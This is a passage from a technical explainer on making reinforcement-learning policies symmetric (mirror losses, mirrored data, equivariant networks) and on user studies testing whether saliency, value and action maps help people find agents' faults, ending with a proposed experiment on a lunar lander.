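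Beylier and colleagues' approach could be adapted to study left-right asymmetry, which they didn't examine. For the lander, the analyst could choose a fixed set of states, add the mirror image of each, and track the attention on each leg's contact flag. Both flags should receive equal attention on average. Without the mirrored states, a difference in attention might only reflect which leg touches the ground more often in the chosen states.

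### Three ways to train a more symmetric agent

If the cause is a bug or an uneven set of starting states, correcting it and retraining is usually best. If the cause is chance in training, there are three common remedies, all of which need a correct mirror transformation M.

A *mirror loss* penalizes the agent for acting differently in mirrored states. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, minimized

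total loss = ordinary training loss + w Σ ‖π(s) − Mπ(Ms)‖²

where π(s) is the policy's average action in state s, and w sets the strength of the penalty. They used w = 4. Suppose a lander's side-engine command is 0.6 in some state and −0.2 in the mirrored state. Mirroring the second command gives 0.2, so the two differ by 0.4, and this state adds 4 × 0.4², or 0.64, to the loss.

Yu and colleagues put the penalty in the loss rather than the reward because the penalty depends directly on the policy's parameters. Their training method assumes that changing the parameters changes how likely each run is, but not its reward.

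The mirror loss doesn't depend on which action is better. If an agent finds a good action on the left, the loss pulls the policy on the right towards it, but also pulls the policy on the left back towards the worse action on the right. Mittal and colleagues found that a larger w made policies more symmetric but slowed learning.

*Mirrored training data* avoids this problem. For each recorded step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the program adds a step from Ms to Ms′ with action Ma and the same reward. If an action works well on the left, the agent becomes more likely to take its mirror image on the right.

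This needs some care with PPO, which limits its updates using an action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. Suppose an agent took an action with a probability of 0.5, but would have taken the mirrored action in the mirrored state with a probability of only 0.001. Dividing by 0.001 would make training unstable, so Mittal and colleagues divide by 0.5, as if a mirrored copy of the agent had taken the mirrored action. They also start with small network weights, so that the untrained policy treats both sides almost alike. The lander's algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, doesn't have this problem because it can learn from actions that its current policy would not choose.

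An *equivariant network* makes the symmetry exact. One simple way to build one is to start with any network f and use

π(s) = ½ [f(s) + Mf(Ms)]

If f gives 0.6 in a state and −0.2 in its mirror image, the new policy gives 0.4 and −0.4. Su and colleagues instead build the symmetry into each layer of the network by making parts of it share weights. Training can't break the symmetry in either design.

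### Results on doors

Su and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, mirrored data and an equivariant network. The table shows the results for robots that trained on both left-hinged and right-hinged doors.

| Method | Symmetry index | Mean success | Spread across seeds | Best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 12.25 | 61% | ±8 | 70% |
| Mirrored data | 3.77 | 50% | ±37 | 75% |
| Equivariant network | 1.65 | 60% | ±17 | 75% |

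Like the equivariant network, mirrored data made the robots more balanced but didn't raise the average success rate. If the spread is the usual sample standard deviation, these figures imply that the three runs with mirrored data had success rates of about 75%, 67% and 8%. One run almost completely failed, and the other two did about as well as the best runs of the other methods.

In the paper's headline result, an equivariant network trained on one kind of door succeeds 65.65% of the time, 4.47 percentage points more than ordinary PPO trained on both kinds (61.18%). When both methods were trained on both kinds of door, ordinary PPO was ahead by 1.3 points. With only three seeds, each difference has a standard error of more than 10 points, so neither shows which method is better.

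In Su and colleagues' experiments, the equivariant network did about 6 points better after training on one kind of door than on both, a difference well within the variation between seeds. They argue that randomizing properties such as joint friction during training made the robot's two sides unequal. But Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Topology* that symmetry only has to hold for the distribution. As with the lander's random terrain, a stiff left leg does no harm if a stiff right leg is equally likely. An equivariant network also treats a left-hinged door as a mirrored right-hinged door, so training on both kinds should be much the same as training on one.

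The remedies helped more in some of the other tasks. On the slope, the agent trained with ordinary PPO sometimes stepped backwards or slipped, and it went about half as far as the agent with the equivariant network in the same time.

### Other comparisons

Mirrored data worked well in all four of Mittal and colleagues' tasks. The largest difference in return between equivalent versions of a task fell from 0.353 to 0.003 in the cart-and-pole task and from 1.022 to 0.124 in the box-climbing task. Average returns rose too, from 15.5 to 17.5 in the box-climbing task.

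*Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary policy, one trained with a mirror loss (a penalty on asymmetry) and an equivariant network on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In simulation, the ordinary policy took steps of 0.13 metres with one foot and 0.25 metres with the other. Its speed differed from the commanded speed by an average of 16.4 centimetres per second, compared with 13.9 for the mirror loss and 9.9 for the equivariant network. (The mirror loss figure is from the results table; the paper's text gives 12.2.) The robot trained with the mirror loss still tended to drift to the left, so a penalty can reduce a bias without removing it.

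The equivariant network's advantage came partly from its critic, which gives a state and its mirror image the same value. When Nie and colleagues replaced this critic with an ordinary one, the error rose to 11.1.

Wei and colleagues' results are less favourable to equivariant networks. They trained a four-legged robot with five seeds for each method, with a failed joint in some training episodes. They then tested the robots on a figure-eight course and excluded any seed if all 16 simulated robots fell within the first 50 steps. All five seeds passed with ordinary PPO, as did all five with mirrored data, but only two of five passed with a standard equivariant network. This gap could be luck, because if seven of ten runs pass and the two methods being compared are equally reliable, a split as uneven as five to two occurs about 17% of the time.

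Wei and colleagues also designed an equivariant network that follows the layout of the robot's joints and limbs. All five of its seeds passed, and it had the lowest average error in speed on the course, 0.061 metres per second compared with 0.077 for mirrored data. The network encodes the robot's structure as well as its symmetry, so the improvement may not come from symmetry alone.

Wei and colleagues also got different humanoid results from Nie and colleagues, although both teams used a G1. In Wei's simulation, the standard equivariant network had an error of 0.403 metres per second, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.395. The teams used different training algorithms and tests, so the benefit of an equivariant network seems to depend on the rest of the setup.

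An incorrect symmetry can seriously harm performance. Wei and colleagues tested a network that treats all four legs as interchangeable, ignoring the difference between front and back. When they added mirrored data, the network's average speed error on the course rose from 0.089 to 0.293 metres per second. They suggest that the network's built-in assumption conflicted with the real left-right symmetry in the added data.

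### States that are their own mirror image

An equivariant policy has trouble in states that are their own mirror image, as when the car heads straight for a tree. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) describes a humanoid standing with its feet together. If its policy is deterministic and equivariant, it can't take a first step, because lifting the left foot would require lifting the right one too. It could jump with both feet, but it would land in another state that is its own mirror image, so it can never start walking unless something outside the policy disturbs it. Nearby states are also difficult, because a neural network's actions usually change gradually from one state to the next.

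Nie and colleagues, like Su and colleagues, add the phase of the stride to the state. Mirroring a state then also moves the phase forward by half a stride, so the standing robot and its mirror image are no longer the same state. The policy can therefore lift the left foot at one phase and the right foot half a stride later.

Abreu and colleagues use a mirror loss, but switch it off for states close to their own mirror image and where it would replace a better action with a worse one.

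The lander doesn't need any of these solutions to land. When it is upright above the centre of the pad with no sideways speed or spin, the sensible side-engine command is 0, which is its own mirror image.

### When the robot is not symmetric

Exact symmetry can be a disadvantage on a real robot, whose weight may be uneven and whose motors may have worn differently. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a limb with a constant unwanted torque of +3. If the best command in one state is −8, the total torque is −5. The mirrored movement needs a total of +5, so the best command there is +2. Simply reversing the sign of −8 would give +8, which is far too strong. The correct rule for this limb is

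mirrored command = −command − 6

The method learns such corrections during training. It did as well as or better than the alternatives in most cases when tested on a simulated four-legged robot with deliberately added imbalances.

Su and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tried the turning task on a real robot. Policies trained with ordinary PPO failed. The equivariant network and the policy trained with mirrored data could both turn 90 degrees in either direction, but the mirrored-data policy was more stable and succeeded in nine of ten trials. The researchers think the equivariant network was more sensitive to small differences between the robot's two sides.

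The door task gave the opposite result. An equivariant network trained only on right-hinged doors opened both left- and right-hinged doors on the real robot, but the policy trained with mirrored data often relied on one front leg and pushed weakly. Su and colleagues suggest that small flaws in the robot matter less here because most of the symmetry is in the task, and the doors are mirror images whatever the condition of the robot's motors.

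## Testing whether the maps help people

A paired mirror test can confirm that an agent does worse on one side, but someone first has to suspect that it does. Maps are meant to prompt such suspicions. Their success depends on the people reading them, so testing it requires experiments with human participants.

### Liking, trusting, predicting and finding faults

An experiment of this kind can measure whether people like an explanation, trust the agent, can predict its behaviour, and can find a fault in it. Researchers usually measure liking and trust with ratings, for example from 1 to 5. They can check predictions and reported faults against what the agent does.

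People can rate a map more highly without understanding the agent any better. A value map with ten large regions is easier to read than one with 400, so people may well prefer it, even if the averaging has hidden a strip of states where the agent crashes. People who misread a map also get no sign of their mistake, and a wrong idea of an agent can feel just as clear as a right one. Higher trust isn't desirable in itself either, because a good explanation should lower people's trust in an agent that has a serious fault.

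Predicting behaviour and finding faults are also different skills. Suppose a lander treats left and right alike in 95% of states. A reader who assumes it always does will predict its behaviour correctly 95% of the time but miss the fault in the other 5% of states.

### Identifying an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (October 2025), Towers, Du and colleagues tested explanations using questions with objectively correct answers. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so it learned to die quickly. Each question showed a moment in the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, and the participant had to pick that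 agent's goal from the four.

The 100 participants, recruited online in North America and the UK, each answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of the agent in a similar situation during its training
- a chart and description of the rewards predicted for the next 40 steps
- a sentence naming the agent's next action
- a saliency map for the agent's next action

Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%. In the table, "confident" answers are those that participants marked as confident or very confident.

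| Explanation | Accuracy | Confident answers | Accuracy of confident answers | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Confidence did not reliably predict accuracy. With the training video, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. But with the next-action sentence, only 21% of "very confident" answers were right, slightly worse than guessing.

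The ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants said they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, and presumably they did. But "move left" fits all four goals, so understanding the sentence did little to help them identify which one the agent had learned. The reward forecast got the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, yet came second in accuracy.

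The forecast's advantage came mainly from one goal. In 50.5% of cases, participants recognized the agent that had learned to die quickly, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards and they could identify it by the minus sign. On the other three goals, they did little better than chance.

Accuracy on a single goal can also reflect a habit of guessing that goal. With the next-action sentence, participants correctly identified the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, but they also chose "survive" for about a third of the questions about the other agents. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive.

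No group in the study saw the game without an explanation, so part of the video's lead may come from watching the agent play for longer. Towers and colleagues report that some participants found the task confusing and that the survey had no attention checks. Each explanation also covered a single moment, so the results don't show how well people would do with a map of the whole state space.

Ratings also don't always rise when performance does. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, asked 20 people questions about teams of simulated robots, such as which robots could do a task and which task had to come first. Participants averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with a new summary of the team's plans and 3.1 with separate flowcharts for each robot. They knew their scores before they gave their ratings, but only one of seven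 ratings, completeness, was significantly higher for the new summary. In a second study, with 21 people and written explanations, scores and all seven ratings rose.

### Spotting a planted flaw

In one of the earliest tests of whether maps help people find faults, Greydanus and colleagues planted the flaw themselves. They trained two agents to imitate an expert *Breakout* player. For one agent, a row of pixels at the top of the screen showed the expert's most probable action. The other agent saw random values there and had to learn from the game itself. Both played well, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

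Thirty-one students watched videos of the two agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and were asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Sound agent | Flawed agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

That is a rise from 11 students to 18. Many said they switched because the flawed agent attended mainly to "the green dots". The maps evidently gave them useful evidence, but the same students watched the videos twice, so some of the improvement could come from the second viewing. A separate group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much. Students could also infer from the question that one agent was worse, so the study can't show how often people would suspect a sound agent after seeing its saliency maps.

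In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 participants, none of them computer science students, into four groups. All of them watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of four objects to attack. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the future reward the agent predicted for each action, split into six types, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing it, and at the end they described how the agent worked.

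People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither, but no explanation consistently improved people's predictions. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants with both complained of too much information, and that group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. On decisions that went against people's intuitions, no group did better than guessing.

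The agent also had an unplanned fault. It predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forces, even for many actions that attacked enemies. During training it had sometimes attacked friendly forces at random, and its predictions still allowed for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Only eight participants mentioned the fault, and all of them had seen the reward bars. If the four groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 13% of the people who had the bars. Nobody had asked them to look for faults, so more might have found it if prompted. Still, the result suggests a fault in predicted values is hard to notice without seeing those values.

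### Frequent states or valuable ones

The study that comes closest to comparing density with value used video clips instead of maps. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps on logs to cross a river. One agent played well. Another could see cars from too far away and was overcautious. A third had received such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never tried to cross it.

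Sequeira and Gervasio made 11 kinds of video summary for each agent. Some showed states that the agent visited often or rarely, some showed states of high or low value, and the rest used other criteria or mixtures. They recruited 82 people online and kept the answers of 77. Each participant saw six kinds of summary and said where each agent spent most time and where it needed more practice, choosing from the river, the road and two strips of grass. The researchers compared these answers with the agents' records using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower numbers mean closer agreement.

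| Divergence on "needs more practice" | Good agent | Overcautious agent | River-avoiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half frequent, half rare states | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Half high-value, half low-value states | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| One clip of each type | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Clips chosen by frequency gave people the most accurate picture here, but no summary was best for every agent and question. Clips of only good or only bad moments tended to mislead people. Putting one clip of each type into a summary didn't solve the problem and left people the least confident.

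All 11 summaries scored badly on the river-avoiding agent, with divergences from 0.44 to 0.80, partly because of the scoring method. It used the number of deaths in each region to measure how much the agent needed practice there, and this agent never died in the river because it never went in. A participant who correctly answered "the river" therefore worsened the score. Sequeira and Gervasio themselves describe jumping onto the logs as the agent's main difficulty. A study of fault-finding needs an answer key based on the fault itself, which a count of failures may not provide.

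### Tools with action and value maps

*PolicyExplainer* is an interactive tool with a map of an agent's states coloured by action, a panel of state values, and a panel that compares the predicted returns of different actions. Users can also ask why the agent took an action, and the tool shows rules from a decision tree as the explanation.

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations from its tool, *PolicyExplainer*, with written ones. Ten graduate students rated explanations of a simulated taxi's decisions from 1 to 7. All ten gave *PolicyExplainer* a 6 or 7 for ease of understanding and for increasing their trust in the agent, and all preferred it to the text. Three HIV researchers also liked the tool when they tried it on an agent that recommends drug treatments.

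These results are about liking and trust. The researchers timed participants, but each participant decided when they had understood, and nobody checked whether they were right. One part of the study came close to testing whether people could find faults. A robot could carry two boxes but had learned to carry only one at a time, and participants said the tool helped them make sense of this. Mishra and colleagues could have tested fault-finding by counting how many people discovered the habit by themselves, with and without the tool.

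The best evidence that people can use maps to find an agent's weak spots comes from a driving game. In *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, Groß, Klauck and colleagues built a tool for inspecting agents that steer a car around a grid. It draws a small symbol at each position for a chosen speed and direction of travel. The simplest symbol shows the agent's action, and the most detailed one shows the predicted return of each of the nine possible actions.

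Twenty people who already knew about training neural networks used the tool to judge several policies. They answered 84% of multiple-choice questions correctly, including questions about where a policy was weak or dangerous. They then correctly identified 80% of the places where a policy had got worse with further training when given a list of candidates. When they had to find such places themselves, 95% of their answers were correct. If the 95% is the share of named places that were correct, it doesn't count the places people missed.

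The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the symbols helped. Experts might have done nearly as well with a list of crashes. More than half of the participants liked the simple action symbols best, while the 30% who chose the detailed ones were mostly the more experienced users.

### Reading a story into a picture

Experts can also make mistakes with saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was just more saliency maps from other runs of the game. Some claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an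 enemy, and it is hard to say what observation could prove this wrong.

Beylier and colleagues cited the 7% figure in November 2025 as the share of "interpretability claims" that researchers had verified by experiment. The original count covers only claims from saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents, and it is now seven years old. It doesn't measure how often researchers test their readings of value or action maps, although they have much the same temptation to skip the test.

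Atrey and colleagues also tested some readings themselves. In *Breakout*, players often try to knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind it. One saliency map was bright around such a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers mirrored the bricks from left to right, and then mirrored the ball and paddle too, but the saliency pattern depended on the tunnel's position and didn't carry over in either case.

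This counts against the simple reading of the picture, but it doesn't show how well the agent aims. An agent could hit tunnels equally well on both sides even if its network responds to them differently. Counting how often it sends the ball through mirrored tunnels would test the behaviour directly.

Another test used *Amidar*, a maze game with enemies. The saliency maps had given the researchers the impression that enemies close to the player were more salient. They measured the distance and saliency of each enemy over 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency.

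The displayed score in *Amidar* was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers altered the score in four ways, for example by fixing it or resetting it at intervals. Saliency followed nearly the same pattern each time, but the agent's reward fell by different amounts. So the saliency map could not show how much a change in the score would reduce the agent's reward.

### Turning a reading into a prediction

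The remedy is to treat what someone sees on a map as a hypothesis. Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for claims from saliency maps:

these objects are salient → the agent has learned this → it behaves like this

A claim in this form specifies what to change and what should happen next. Beylier and colleagues respond to the criticism similarly. They compare agents under controlled conditions, test the agents' behaviour and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

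The same approach works for Bewley and Lawry's suggestion that their lander approaches more widely from the right because its side engine tends to fire left in a band at a height of about 1. An analyst can make the side-engine command symmetric within the band, using the averaging formula given earlier for equivariant networks, and leave the agent unchanged everywhere else. Suppose the paired mirror test gives a gap of 12 points between left and right before the change. If the asymmetry in the band causes the gap, the gap should shrink considerably. If it stays near 12, the explanation is wrong. Making the same change in an equally wide band at another height is a useful control, because any interference with the agent might alter the gap. The analyst should write down the expected result beforehand and use new flights, since the idea came from the old ones.

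### The missing comparison

None of these studies directly compares density, value, action and derivative maps as ways of finding an unintended asymmetry. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run on the lander.

**Agents.** The researchers start with landers whose networks treat left and right alike, and confirm this with the paired mirror test. They then plant a bias in half of the landers and leave the rest unchanged. One might respond too weakly to a right tilt, and another might brake too late on the left. The favoured side and the type of bias should vary between agents, because action maps would have an unfair advantage if every bias were an odd engine command. Some of the landers should also have a habit that doesn't reduce their reward, to test whether people mistake it for a fault.

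Four groups of participants each see a different type of map. A fifth group sees all four, to test whether the extra information overwhelms people. A sixth sees only the scores and videos of a few landings. All the maps of an agent use the same flights and grid.

**Questions.** Participants first say whether anything seems wrong with the agent. They get no hint about left and right, because an analyst who already suspects a left-right bias can run the mirror test and doesn't need a map. They then say whether the agent does worse on one side, which side, and where the problem arises. At the end, they rate their confidence, their trust and the map.

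**Outcomes.** The *detection rate* is the share of biased agents that people identify as biased. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of unbiased agents that they wrongly call biased. Both are necessary, because someone who calls every agent biased has a perfect detection rate. A standard way to combine them is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell the two kinds of agent apart. These results are invented:

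| Map | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Value | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |

Readers of the density map catch more of the biased agents, but they also wrongly flag half of the sound ones. Readers of the value map are better at telling the two apart. Which map is more useful depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. If checking a suspicion takes only a few minutes of simulation, the density map might be the better choice despite its lower d′.

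**Sample size.** Several answers from one person are not independent, so the number of people matters more than the number of answers. Suppose detection rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 40 people per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12 or 13 points. Six groups would need 240 people, roughly twice as many as in the largest study described here.
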